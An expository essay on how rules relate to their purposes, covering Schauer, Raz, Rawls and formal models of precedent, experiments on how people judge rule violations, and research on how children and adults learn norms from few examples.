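In Schauer's account, sometimes failing to serve its purpose is part of what makes something a rule. Lawmakers who set the minimum driving age at sixteen want responsible drivers, and they know that some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults do not. A decision-maker can treat the age limit as a rule of thumb and set it aside whenever it conflicts with its purpose. Or he can treat it as what Schauer calls an entrenched generalization, which counts as a reason for the decision even where following it defeats its purpose. Schauer reserves the word "rule" for the second. He argues that a rule of thumb provides no reason of its own, since a decision-maker who uses one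 would have reached the same decisions from the purpose alone.

There are intermediate positions between these extremes. A decision-maker might, for example, look for the best result in each case but count the value of having a rule as one consideration among others. Schauer calls this rule-sensitive particularism. It differs from strict rule-following because a strong enough reason in a given case can still outweigh the rule.

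Lawyers often defend strict rules because they make decisions predictable. A traveler who has read the station statute knows that she must stay awake, whereas one who depends on a judge's sense of its purpose can only guess. Schauer thinks lawyers often overstate this argument, and he bases his own case mostly on who gets to decide. A police officer who may ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour, and nobody else, only has to measure speeds. If he is told to "ensure safe driving", he also decides what safe driving is, a decision that a strict rule would leave to the rule maker.

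In his later article on the park, Schauer adds that societies sometimes accept a bad result to keep judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules, since those officials may be mistaken about what the best result is. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* extends this concern to ordinary citizens. It argues that if drivers believe a traffic rule is only a rough calculation of how to travel safely, a rational driver will make the calculation himself. Some drivers will be right to depart from the rule, but others will make the errors it was designed to prevent. This challenges the idea that people apply norms better when they know the reasons, because here knowing the reason for a rule leads some drivers to misapply it.

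A made-up example shows when the challenge succeeds. Suppose that over a year an officer finds 1,000 people asleep in the station, of whom 950 have moved in for the night and 50 are waiting for late trains. If he fines everyone, he makes 50 mistakes by the standard of the rule's purpose. If he tries to apply the purpose, he might recognize 40 of the 50 passengers but also believe 95 of the others when they falsely claim to be waiting for a train, which makes 10 + 95 = 105 mistakes. To make fewer mistakes than he would by fining everyone, he would have to wrongly believe fewer than 40 of the 950, or about 4%.

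Now suppose a rail strike strands so many travelers that 500 of the 1,000 sleepers are passengers. The same officer, no better at judging people than before, makes 100 + 50 = 150 mistakes if he follows the purpose and 500 if he follows the text. When half the sleepers are passengers, following the purpose produces fewer mistakes as long as he is more likely to believe a real passenger than an impostor.

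An imperfect judge may therefore do better by following a rule's text when conditions resemble those its drafters expected, and by following its purpose when they don't. Extending a norm to new situations involves the second kind of case. The arithmetic doesn't settle which approach is better there, though, because an officer's judgment may also get worse in unfamiliar conditions.

Schauer has to accept that a rule's purpose shows where the rule gives the wrong answer, because he defines over- and under-inclusion by comparing a rule with its purpose. But he rejects the further claim that everyone who notices a wrong answer should be free to correct it. A station guard may know that the passenger is harmless, but changing the rule may still be the legislature's job.

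### Reasons that a rule excludes

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave another explanation of how someone can understand a rule's purpose and still be wrong to act on that purpose. In his account, a rule is a reason to do what it requires and also an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are.

For example, two neighbors might ask an arbitrator to settle a quarrel about a fence. The arbitrator considers where an old hedge used to stand, among other things, and decides that they should split the cost. If one neighbor then refuses to pay because he thinks the hedge stood on the other side, he defeats the point of having an arbitrator, even if he is right about the hedge. The arbitrator has already taken the hedge into account, and her decision was supposed to end the argument about it.

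Such a decision doesn't exclude every reason. If the neighbors learn that the arbitrator took a bribe, they needn't pay. If a house catches fire, the fire brigade may knock down the fence. Telling these reasons apart from the hedge requires knowing roughly why the neighbors went to arbitration and what they asked the arbitrator to settle.

If Raz is right, a learner needs the purpose of a rule to judge how far the exclusion extends. But a learner who knows the purpose without understanding the exclusion will keep reopening questions the rule was supposed to settle. It will reconsider the hedge and extend the norm incorrectly because it is reasoning from the purpose.

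Promises raise a similar problem. *Two Concepts of Rules*, by the philosopher Rawls (1955), defends utilitarianism, the view that what is right depends on what has the best consequences overall. Critics objected that a utilitarian would break a promise to a dying friend whenever slightly more good would come of it. Rawls answered by distinguishing the justification of a practice from the justification of an action that falls under it. The good that promising does justifies having the practice, but not each decision to keep or break a promise. If people could break their word whenever doing so seemed best, nobody could rely on promises, and the practice would be far less useful.

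This answer draws on two views of rules. On the summary view, a rule summarizes what people have found to be best in many separate cases, so the cases come before the rule. Rawls favors the practice view for promising, where the practice comes before the cases because nobody could make or break a promise without it.

The practice of promising allows some defenses. For example, Rawls accepts that a promisor may be excused if keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. But the practice doesn't allow the general defense that breaking the promise seemed best on the whole. So the purpose of promising still matters, but it matters when people decide which defenses to recognize.

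In the case of the forgotten Saturday invitation, a promisor who reasons directly from the purpose of protecting expectations will stay home. On Rawls's account, he should instead ask whether forgetting counts as a release under the practice of promising. Perhaps it shouldn't, since people who want to get out of a promise could too easily persuade themselves that the other person had forgotten.

Rawls's argument fits norms that create the acts they govern, as Searle's constitutive rules do. It is harder to apply to regulative norms, such as a norm against hitting people. His distinction gives less reason to keep the purpose of those norms out of individual decisions, although Schauer's worry about bad judgment still applies.

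### What an earlier case settles

In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a court's decision can bind later courts. Learning the law from earlier decisions is somewhat like learning a norm from examples, except that the decisions often include the court's reasons.

A later court can sometimes decline to follow a precedent because the new case differs in a relevant way, a practice lawyers call distinguishing. This is puzzling if precedents create rules, because a rule would normally apply to the new case despite the difference. Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that precedents create reasons instead. On his view, the first court decided that the reasons for one side were stronger on the facts before it, and later courts have to treat that decision as correct. Raz had described distinguishing as a limited power to narrow the earlier rule.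 McBride objects in *No Reasons* (2018) that Lamond misdescribes Raz's account in important ways.

The philosopher Horty (2011) turned ideas like these into a formal logic in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, and several other theorists have since modified and extended it. Mullins (2026) sets out two versions in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. Both describe a dispute as a set of factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favor one side. Let P be the factors that favored the winner of the earlier case and Q those that favored the loser. Let P′ and Q′ be the factors that favor the same two sides in a new case.

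In the **result model**, only the facts and the outcome of the earlier case bind. A new case must come out the same way if the side that won before has at least as strong a case now, meaning that every factor in P is present and no opposing factor falls outside Q.

In the **reason model**, the court's stated reason also binds later courts. That reason, R, consists of one or more of the factors in P. A new case must come out the same way if it contains every factor in R and no opposing factor outside Q. This is because the court has ranked R above all the factors that favored the loser, and later courts may not reverse that ranking.

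| Model | The earlier case binds when |
|---|---|
| Result | P ⊆ P′ and Q′ ⊆ Q |
| Reason | R ⊆ P′ and Q′ ⊆ Q |

Mullins illustrates the reason model with an airline that refuses to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile. The crocodile is on a leash or in a cage, which favors the passenger, but it is a safety or hygiene risk, which favors the airline. The court finds for the airline because of the risk. A later passenger wants to bring a dog that is also on a leash and poses the same kind of risk. She can't win by pointing to the leash, since the first court ranked the risk above it. But the dog is her assistance animal, which the first court never weighed, so the second court may find for her on that ground.

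To see how much a stated reason adds, suppose six possible factors favor passengers and six favor airlines. Any combination can occur, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible cases. In the only earlier case, the passenger won. Four factors favored her: the dog was an assistance animal, was on a leash, had its own ticket and was vaccinated. The hygiene risk and her failure to give notice favored the airline.

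Under the result model, the earlier case settles a new one only if all four of the passenger's original factors are present again. Her other two possible factors may each be present or absent, which gives 2² = 4 combinations. The airline may have any combination of its two original factors but no others, which gives another 4. The earlier case therefore settles 4 × 4 = 16 cases.

Suppose the court said that the passenger won because the dog was an assistance animal. A new case then needs only that factor, and the other five can each be present or absent, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. There are still 4 combinations on the airline's side, so the earlier case settles 32 × 4 = 128 cases, eight times as many.

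The more factors the court includes in its reason, the fewer cases the reason settles. If a learner doesn't even know which side each factor favors, the earlier case settles only identical cases, because any difference might favor the airline.

| What a later court has to go on | Cases settled out of 4,096 |
|---|---|
| Facts and outcome, without knowing which side each fact favors | 1 |
| Facts and outcome, knowing which side each fact favors | 16 |
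| A stated reason citing three factors | 32 |
| A stated reason citing two factors | 64 |
| A stated reason citing one factor | 128 |

Even 128 is only about 3% of the 4,096 possible cases. Of these, 3,840 stay open under both models because they contain at least one factor for the airline that the first court never weighed. The stated reason settles half of the remaining 256. Suppose someone with a severe allergy is sitting next to the dog. The first court ranked the passenger's need for an assistance animal above a hygiene risk and a lack of notice, but that ranking gives no way to work out where an allergy belongs. A later court may therefore find for either side without contradicting the earlier decision.

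The count treats every combination of factors as equally likely, but in real disputes some combinations are more common than others. If most passengers with assistance dogs also keep them on a leash, vaccinate them and buy them tickets, the 16 cases might cover much of what reaches the courts. A stated reason helps most when new cases combine the old factors in unfamiliar ways.

A "reason" in this model is also less than a full justification. The court that cites the assistance dog names a deciding fact but doesn't explain why it matters. The purpose of the decision might be to give disabled people equal access to travel. Knowing this could help a later court deal with the allergy, for example by asking whether moving one of the two passengers would protect both. The formal model leaves out this reasoning. It also starts with a complete list of factors and the side each one favors, which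 a learner who has only seen earlier cases would first have to discover.

A single well-chosen example can settle as many cases as the stated reason. Suppose the earlier passenger had only an assistance dog in her favor, with no leash, ticket or vaccination, and won against the same two factors. The outcome alone would then settle 128 cases, because a new case would need only that one factor in the passenger's favor. A court that cites one factor out of four is in effect saying that it would have decided this harder case the same way. Courts have to wait for such a case, but a teacher who can choose the examples might present it.

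### When the stated reason is wrong

The number of cases a stated reason settles doesn't depend on whether the reason is a good one. Suppose the passenger rightly won because she needed the dog, but the judge wrote that she won because it was on a leash. The precedent still settles 128 cases. In 64 of them the dog is on a leash but isn't an assistance animal, and later courts must find for the passenger even if nothing else favors her. The precedent doesn't settle another 64 cases, in which an assistance dog is not on a leash, although the correct reason would have settled them. The 16 cases that the outcome settles by itself are unaffected, since the dog in each is both an assistance animal and on a leash.

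Judges who explain their decisions take this risk whether or not they mean to make rules. The law professor Sherwin observes that some judges announce rules outright and others state reasons from which later outcomes follow, but both are making general law for the future.

Sometimes a missing factor protects later courts from the mistake, because its absence counts for the other side. If a dog is not on a leash, for example, the airline gains an argument. But the absence of a factor is often neutral. In Mullins's example from trade-secrets law, bribing a company's employee counts against the defendant, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in his favor. The fact that a pet is not an assistance animal may also be neutral, in which case a court that wants to avoid the bad precedent has no new factor to distinguish it by.

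A court may be able to reinterpret the precedent instead. English courts once held that an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords later avoided this doctrine by reading the earlier cases as applying only where both employees were engaged in the same activity. In the airline example, a court could declare that the first passenger had really won because her dog was on a leash and was an assistance animal. The reason would then include two factors and settle 64 cases, none involving an ordinary pet.

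This repair works equally well on good reasons. Mullins proves that if courts may narrow every precedent as far as its facts allow, the reason model collapses into the result model. In the example, successive rounds of narrowing reduce the count from 128 to 64, 32 and then 16. Distinguishing has the opposite effect, because each new decision adds a ranking that later courts must respect. Horty therefore treats narrowing as a way of overruling a precedent. Mullins agrees, but calls it constrained overruling, since the facts and outcome of the earlier case still bind. He suggests that an informal constraint keeps courts from narrowing reasons at will. The way later cases receive a precedent can make one reading of it stand out, which makes that reading harder for a court to avoid.

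## How people apply a rule when they know its purpose

Hart and Fuller relied on their own and their readers' intuitions when they argued about the rule "no vehicles in the park". In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) gave similar cases to about a thousand volunteers. The volunteers learned what a rule said and what had prompted it, then judged whether someone had broken it.

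The first experiment used Schauer's restaurant example. Its 272 participants read that after a customer's dog ran around barking, the restaurant's owner banned dogs to keep them from disturbing customers. Each participant judged four of eight later arrivals and also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each was a dog and whether it bothered anyone. The table gives the average answers for five of the eight.

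| Arrival | Said it broke the rule | "Was a dog" | "Bothered other customers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| Quiet dog | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

The quiet dog and the guide dog had almost the same scores, both as dogs and as nuisances, yet nearly twice as many people said the quiet dog broke the rule. Neither the rule's text nor its stated purpose explains that gap. Perhaps participants thought the guide dog's owner had a good reason to bring it, or knew many real restaurants have to admit guide dogs.

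### Clean shoes and muddy feet

For their main test, Struchiner and colleagues wrote four versions of a case for each of four rules: no shoes in the house, no vehicles in the park, no sleeping at the station and no cellphones in class. Across the four versions, a person violated both the rule's text and its purpose, only the text, only the purpose, or neither. Each of 200 volunteers saw all four kinds of case, each under a different rule.

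Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, repeated the test with eight rules and 119 new participants, who had to answer quickly. Both sets of results are below. The shoes rule is used as an example, but the percentages are for all the rules together.

| Example | What it breaks | Found a violation, 2020 | Found a violation, 2024 |
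|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Text and purpose | 93% | 95% |
| New, clean shoes | Text only | 62% | 65% |
| Bare, muddy feet | Purpose only | 22% | 26% |
| Bare, clean feet | Neither | 4% | 4% |

People objected to clean shoes far more often than to muddy feet. This is the opposite of what a strong reading of Fuller predicts, which is that people care mainly about a rule's purpose. Purpose still made a difference. In the 2020 results, keeping the floor clean lowered the share of volunteers who found a violation by 31 percentage points when the person being judged wore shoes, and dirtying it raised the share by 18 points when the person did not. About half of the 200 volunteers had some legal training, and their answers followed the same pattern.

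The park rule was the one exception. Struchiner and colleagues used a toy car as the case that broke the rule's text but not its purpose, but participants mostly thought that a toy car wasn't a vehicle, so for them it broke neither. Schauer had raised a similar doubt about whether the truck on its pedestal was a vehicle.

### How the question affects the verdict

The volunteers in these experiments had also answered separate questions about the rule's text and purpose. Struchiner and colleagues suspected that these questions had affected the verdicts, so they next gave 175 people a set of borderline cases and asked each person only one kind of question. In one case, Congress has banned sending text messages while driving, and a driver named Felipe causes a serious accident while dictating a message to his phone. Some participants judged whether Felipe had broken the law, others whether he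 had sent a text message while driving, and others whether he was morally to blame. Across 24 such cases, verdicts on whether the rule had been broken followed judgments of blame about as closely as they followed judgments of the text.

Borderline cases might explain that result, because a vague text gives less guidance. A further experiment with 364 people therefore used clear cases again and varied the questions. When participants were not asked about blame, they gave people who had broken only the text and people who had broken only the purpose almost the same average rating for breaking the rule, 3.46 and 3.54 out of 7. When participants also had to say whether the person was to blame, they were stricter toward people who had broken only the text, whose average rose to 4.58, while the average for people who had broken only the purpose was 3.45.

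Struchiner and colleagues attribute this to how people understand conversations. Someone who hears both "was he to blame?" and "did he break the rule?" will assume the questions are about different things, and will probably take the second to be about the rule's wording.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Engelmann and colleagues asked only one question per case, and their participants still judged clean shoes a violation more than twice as often as muddy feet. Those participants judged twelve cases in a row under each rule, which may also have drawn attention to the wording. How much more the text counts than the purpose therefore seems to depend on the details of the experiment, and the 62% and 22% could differ under another design.

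### Why people disagree

About two thirds of participants said that clean shoes broke the rule, and a third said they did not. Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations for such splits. The ordinary concept of a rule may contain two sets of criteria, one about wording and one about moral purpose, which usually lead to the same verdict. Or the concept may be entirely about wording, and people may say "he didn't break the rule" when they mean "leave him alone". Their own results fit both explanations.

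Later experiments give some support to the idea of two sets of criteria. Engelmann and colleagues found that people took about 2.3 seconds to judge the easy cases, 2.7 seconds when someone had broken only the purpose, and 3.0 seconds when someone had broken only the text. The slower judgments suggest that people noticed both standards and had to choose between them, although a wish to spare a harmless guest might also have slowed them down.

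People rely more on a rule's text when they have time to deliberate. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2023) gave some participants four seconds to answer and made others wait at least 15 seconds and write down their reasons. When someone broke only the rule's text, 52% of the hurried group and 67% of the delayed group found a violation. When someone broke only its purpose, the shares were 43% and 26%. One might have expected the reverse, since applying the wording seems to take less thought than considering the purpose.

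Engelmann and colleagues suggest, drawing on earlier work by Hannikainen and others, that people who reflect may see the text as a focal point, an answer people can settle on without discussion because each expects the others to choose it. Suppose two guards judge cases independently, and each finds a violation 65% of the time when someone has broken a rule's text without defeating its purpose. They will agree in 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, of those cases, which is little better than tossing coins. They would always agree if both followed the text, but following the purpose would guarantee agreement only if they had the same purpose in mind and made the same judgment about whether the act defeated it. So even a guard who understands a rule's purpose perfectly may have a reason to apply the text if it matters that other guards reach the same verdict.

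### Good purposes and bad ones

In 2019 the Irish courts considered whether an Australian named Roderick Jones qualified for citizenship, which required a year of "continuous residence" in Ireland. The High Court took this to rule out even a day trip abroad. The Court of Appeal called that reading too literal and allowed up to six weeks of travel. Flanagan and colleagues use the case to ask whether people who depart from a rule's text are following the rule maker's purpose or their own sense of what is reasonable.

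Earlier experiments could not separate these possibilities because they used only rules with decent purposes, so breaking a rule's purpose also meant doing something bad. Flanagan and colleagues separated them by giving some rules bad purposes. In one story, a family adopts the rule "Do not touch anyone outside the home", either to avoid a dangerous virus or to keep its race pure. They gave stories like this to 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland, who rated from 1 to 7 whether somebody had broken the rule.

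| | Good purpose | Bad purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Broke neither text nor purpose | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Broke the purpose only | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Broke the text only | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Broke both | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Acting against a rule's purpose raised the ratings by about two points on average when the purpose was good. When the purpose was bad, the increase was about a third of a point, which could easily be chance. If participants had simply been carrying out the rule maker's wishes, the two increases should have been similar.

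Moral disapproval can affect how people apply a rule even when it has nothing to do with the rule's purpose. In another experiment, all the rules had good purposes, but some of the people who broke only the text had done something unrelated that was wrong. For example, a customer with a quiet dog had carried it in an uncomfortable carrier just after an operation. Across four rules, ratings on the rule question averaged 4.37 for these people and 2.60 for people whose stories gave no such reason to disapprove. Participants might have been using the rule question to express disapproval, so a further experiment gave them separate questions for that. The difference was smaller but remained, at 4.74 against 4.06.

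These results make the value of teaching purposes less certain. Two people who learn the same rule and its purpose may still apply the rule differently, because they disagree about whether the purpose is good or whether the person they are judging deserves blame. For example, a harsh landlord and a lenient one may both know that a no-shoes rule protects the carpet, yet enforce it differently.

### Working out what a rule is for

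People often have to guess a rule's purpose, and some purposes are easier to guess than others. Flanagan and colleagues had 78 people rate how likely various purposes were for five familiar rules. On average, participants rated purposes meant to be obvious, such as clean floors for the no-shoes rule, about 78% likely. They rated less obvious ones, such as reducing noise, about 34% likely.

They then told 404 other participants what each rule was for and asked about characters in stories who had broken only its text or only its purpose. When the purpose was hard to guess, breaking the text counted for more than breaking the purpose, with average ratings of about 3.3 and 2.6 on a four-point scale. When the purpose was easy to guess, breaking it counted for slightly more than breaking the text, with ratings of about 2.8 and 2.6. Whether the character knew the purpose made no detectable difference.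 Participants seem to have held characters to purposes the characters could have worked out.

A rule's purpose can also change over time. *Purposes in law and in life* (Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, 2023) tells the story of Lord Bacon, an aristocrat who finds old land mines on his estate. He makes a rule fining trespassers, to protect the poor families who walk across the estate. Years later he comes to despise the poor and uses the rule only to keep them out. In other versions he builds a wall instead of making a rule, and in other stories the purpose changes from bad to good.

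American participants tended to say that the purpose of a rule or wall was the one it currently served, not the one its maker had first intended. They accepted bad purposes as readily as good ones, and they treated rules and physical objects alike. Brazilian lawyers, who saw only the stories about rules, gave the same pattern of answers.

In further experiments, participants considered a law too new to have an established use. A city council of 50 votes unanimously to clear houses from a hillside. In one version, 30 members want to raise land prices and 20 want to protect residents from landslides, and in the other the numbers are reversed. Participants more readily accepted the majority's aim as the law's purpose, though on average they also somewhat agreed that the minority's aim was a purpose. Only the Brazilian lawyers also favored the morally better aim. Almeida and colleagues caution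 that this difference could come from legal training or from nationality, since the participants without legal training were American.

Later work casts some doubt on the finding that morality makes no difference for people without legal training. In *From artifacts to human lives*, Prinzing, Rose and colleagues (2024) asked 3,430 people about the purposes of six kinds of things, including tools, social institutions and human lives. Morality affected the answers for all six. People may still think about rules differently, since the six did not include rules as such, but the earlier experiment was small, and its failure to find an effect is weak evidence against a much larger study.

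If Almeida and colleagues are right about rules, recognizing a rule's purpose and giving it weight are separate steps. Someone may accept that Lord Bacon's rule now exists to keep poor people out, yet not think that a poor man breaks it if he gets in while complying with its text. A learner who knows only the rule's original purpose could also apply it in an outdated way. If the estate's guards still thought the rule was about mines, they might let a poor family through on a path they knew to be safe, even though everyone else now understood the rule differently.

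### What if everyone jumped the queue?

People rarely hear why they should wait in line, but they readily make exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 407 people, 301 of whom passed an attention check, whether someone could go ahead without waiting in 25 situations at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom. At the deli, one customer has dropped his soup spoon and needs another, one wants to buy a second soda, and one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar.

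A simple rule with an exception might be "wait your turn if you want what the line is for." Under this rule, a customer could skip the line to ask a series of questions about next week's catering order, while the diabetic would have to wait to buy something sweet. Awad and colleagues found that this rule did not account for participants' answers. Participants also often disagreed about a case, so no rule that sorts cases into just allowed and forbidden could reproduce their answers.

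Participants also rated how much cutting in line would help or harm the person doing it, various people in the line, and everyone in the line combined. When they were asked what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in line, their answers correlated most strongly with whether they found the act acceptable. Awad and colleagues take this as evidence of universalization, which means deciding whether an act is permissible by asking whether things would go well if everyone felt free to do it.

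People can work out a reason that nobody has stated by universalizing, which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same thing. Suppose 60 people come to a deli at lunchtime and two of them drop their spoons. If everyone who drops a spoon goes straight to the counter, and a new spoon takes five seconds, the others lose ten seconds in all. But if everyone who wants a sandwich goes straight to the counter, there is no line, and the pushiest customers eat first. Someone who thinks this through can work out roughly what a line is for and use that purpose to judge a case that no rule mentions.

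The result of universalizing an act depends on how one describes it, though. One customer in the experiment is very hungry because he has just fasted for 24 hours before a colonoscopy. If every hungry customer cut in, the line would break down, but if only those who had just fasted for a colonoscopy did so, hardly anyone would notice. The same is true of customers in green hats, yet wearing a green hat is no reason to go first. To universalize well, a person already needs some idea of which facts matter, and a learner with a reason gap lacks that idea.

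Universalization also doesn't show which norm a community follows. Letting anyone take any bicycle might work well in Burton if the town had enough bicycles, but people there still aren't allowed to do it.

The correlation has more than one possible explanation. People may have imagined everyone cutting in and then reached a verdict, or they may have disapproved first and then predicted bad results. Half of the participants gave their verdicts before rating the consequences and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference. That suggests the rating questions didn't change the verdicts, but it doesn't show which judgment people formed first.

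### Comparing learners with and without the purpose

None of these experiments compares people who learned a rule with its purpose to people who learned only the rule. In the tests where a rule's text conflicted with its purpose, all participants knew both, and in the queue study, nobody was told a purpose. The experiments show how adults judge written stories that supply the important facts, under rules about shoes, dogs and lines that most of them had known for years. They don't show whether learning a new rule's purpose makes a person better at extending it.

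Research on children is somewhat more relevant because it examines what they apply from one case to another. Five- and six-year-olds tend to remember what happens in a story but miss its lesson. In *Explaining the Moral of the Story*, Walker and Lombrozo (2017) read stories to children of this age and prompted some of them to explain parts of the story. These children were better than a comparison group at finding the moral and applying it to new situations. In some cases, explaining worked better than being told the moral.

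This supports the idea that reasons help people extend rules to new situations, but the children produced the explanations themselves, and the effort of explaining may have helped as much as the content. A stated moral is also closer to a rule than to a reason. The experiments therefore don't show what would have happened if an adult had told the children the moral and explained why it was true.

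A direct test would teach an unfamiliar rule to randomly chosen groups, tell only one group its purpose, and ask them all about new cases. The purpose would have to be hard to guess, or the other groups would work it out, as the 78 people did with clean floors. One of the other groups should receive an additional rule or more examples instead of the purpose. If it did as well as the group that was told the purpose, the benefit would come from having more information rather than from having a reason.

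The experimenters would also have to decide which answers count as correct. Suppose half the test cases break only the rule's text and half break only its purpose, and people answer as Struchiner and colleagues' volunteers did, finding violations in 62% of the first kind and 22% of the second. If the text decides what is correct, they score (62 + 78) ÷ 2 = 70%. If the purpose decides, the same answers score (38 + 22) ÷ 2 = 30%. Scoring by the purpose would also almost automatically favor the group that had heard it. It might be fairer to have the person who made the rule decide all the new cases before the experiment begins, and to score every group against those decisions.

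## How people learn norms without being told the reasons

Parents seldom explain norms to young children. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations in which young children rarely received explicit instruction about moral rules, and most of what they did receive was commands such as "no!" and "don't!". Yet by age three, children have a subtle understanding of what rules cover, sometimes after a single lesson. If they can extend norms correctly from so little instruction, the claim that learners need reasons is wrong, or at least too broad.

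### A rule's scope from a few violations

Many norms forbid causing something but not letting it happen. Someone who steals a bicycle breaks a norm, while a passerby who fails to stop the thief usually doesn't. Adults rarely spell out this difference, but *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that children could infer it from little evidence. In the experiments, summarized in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw sample violations in which someone's action caused an outcome. They then counted other acts that caused other outcomes as violations, but not cases in which someone failed to prevent an outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single sample violation was enough to produce this pattern.

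Nichols and colleagues explain the inference by the size principle, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. Suppose a rule h forbids |h| different cases, and a teacher picks each example at random from among them. The probability of any one example is then 1/|h|, and the probability of n examples is

(1/|h|)^n

When two rules both fit the examples, the examples support the narrower rule more strongly, because a rule that covers fewer cases gives each of them a higher probability. This advantage grows with each additional example that fits both rules.

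Suppose a child with four toys is learning a rule about a shelf. "Don't put a toy on the shelf" covers four possible violations, one for each toy. "Don't let a toy stay on the shelf" covers those four and also four failures to take down a toy that someone else put there. A parent points out three violations, all of which involve somebody putting a toy on the shelf. The probability of these examples is (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under the wide rule, so they favor the narrow rule by 8 to 1.

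In *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, May (2023) illustrates the principle with a friend who picks one of several dice, with six to ten sides, and rolls it 12 times, never getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

The 8 to 1 ratio depends on the parent picking examples at random from everything the rule forbids. If she only notices people putting toys up, she will give the same kind of example whichever rule she has in mind, so her examples favor neither rule. A child who assumes that she picks at random will then be too confident in the narrow rule. This could matter a good deal, since May points out that people often wrong each other by failing to do things, such as paying debts or remembering birthdays.

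The size principle also can't explain why the child extends the rule at all. If the three examples involved a bear, a ball and a train, the rule "don't put the bear, the ball or the train on the shelf" gives them a probability of 1/27, which is higher than under the general rule about toys. Partington and colleagues cite the general result that if every logically possible rule starts out equally likely, the best one always covers only the cases in the sample. A child who applies the rule to the fourth toy must already expect rules to be about kinds of things rather than lists of things.

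Ayars and Nichols tested where such expectations come from. In one study, some participants first learned three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, and others learned three that prohibited only producing it. Both groups then learned a new rule, and the first group was more likely to think that it also prohibited allowing the outcome. In another study, learning three such rules had a stronger effect than learning one. Ayars and Nichols call the learned expectation an overhypothesis, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for a belief about what beliefs of a certain kind are usually like.

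People also have expectations about acts that no rule mentions. In the experiments reported in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who had learned only prohibitions tended to infer that anything else was allowed, while those who had learned only permissions inferred that anything else was forbidden. Those who had learned one of each still tended to infer that other acts were allowed. But participants were less willing to assume that an unmentioned act was allowed if it might cause harm. Nobody had told them that the rules were meant to prevent harm, so they seem to have supplied that purpose themselves.

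These studies are good evidence that learners can use rules they already know to handle a new case when nobody gives a reason. This works as long as the new rule resembles the old ones. Someone who has learned mostly rules about acts will probably misread their first rule that makes people responsible for accidents.

### Whether a rule binds other groups

Partington and colleagues studied how people decide whom a rule applies to. They invented an island with about 100 inhabitants, each either a Hibble or a Glerk. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule." The 480 adult participants then judged whether other individuals, including a ribbon wearer from the other group, were breaking the rule.

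The labeled violators' group varied in size. If the rule applies to everyone and Glerks make up 20% of the island, the chance that four randomly chosen violators are all Glerks is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If Glerks make up 80%, the chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Four Glerk violators in a row are therefore much stronger evidence for a Glerks-only rule when Glerks are a small share of the island. The table compares the adults' answers with those of an ideal learner that initially assigns equal probability to a rule for one group and a rule for everyone.

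| Labeled violators' share of the island | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Ideal learner's probability that the rule covers everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

The adults' answers changed in the predicted direction, but the adults applied the rule to the other group much more often than the ideal learner would. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. That doesn't seem to fully explain the results, at least if we treat the share of adults as a degree of belief. The learner would have to start with odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of a universal rule to match the first row, 10 to 1 to match the second and 2 to 1 to match the third. No single starting point fits all three, so people seem to have responded to the evidence less strongly than the size principle requires.

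A second study with 120 children found a difference by age. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone, including a purple visitor from elsewhere, in 24% of usable trials when the violators came from the small group and in 55% when they came from the large one. Five- and six-year-olds did so about 60% of the time in both cases. The younger children thus extended the rule readily but took little account of the evidence about whom it covered.

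All of these learners had information that footage doesn't contain. Hibbles and Glerks wore ribbons equally often, so a film of the island wouldn't show that anyone might object to either of them wearing one. The only evidence for the rule was the four labels. May says that, in the theory as a whole, the learner's evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which "isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics". Statistical inference can help a child work out how far her elders' rule extends, but not whether they were right to have it.

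### Norms that nobody held

Young children sometimes infer a norm from an action that nobody has labeled as right or wrong. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) had three-year-olds watch an adult take junk out of a trash bag. In one task, she pulled out a branch and a piece of bark, laughed, and used the branch to drag the bark toward her. A puppet that had been asleep then returned and dragged the bark while holding the branch differently. Schmidt and colleagues counted how often the children objected, whether with "You should not do it this way!" or only with "Not like this!".

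Each of the 48 children had four chances to object. On average, they objected 0.94 times if the adult had deliberately shown them the action, 0.81 times if they had merely seen a stranger do it on purpose, and 0.19 times if the stranger had said "Oops!" and seemed to move the object by accident. An earlier experiment with proper tools and another 48 children gave the same pattern, with averages of 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38.

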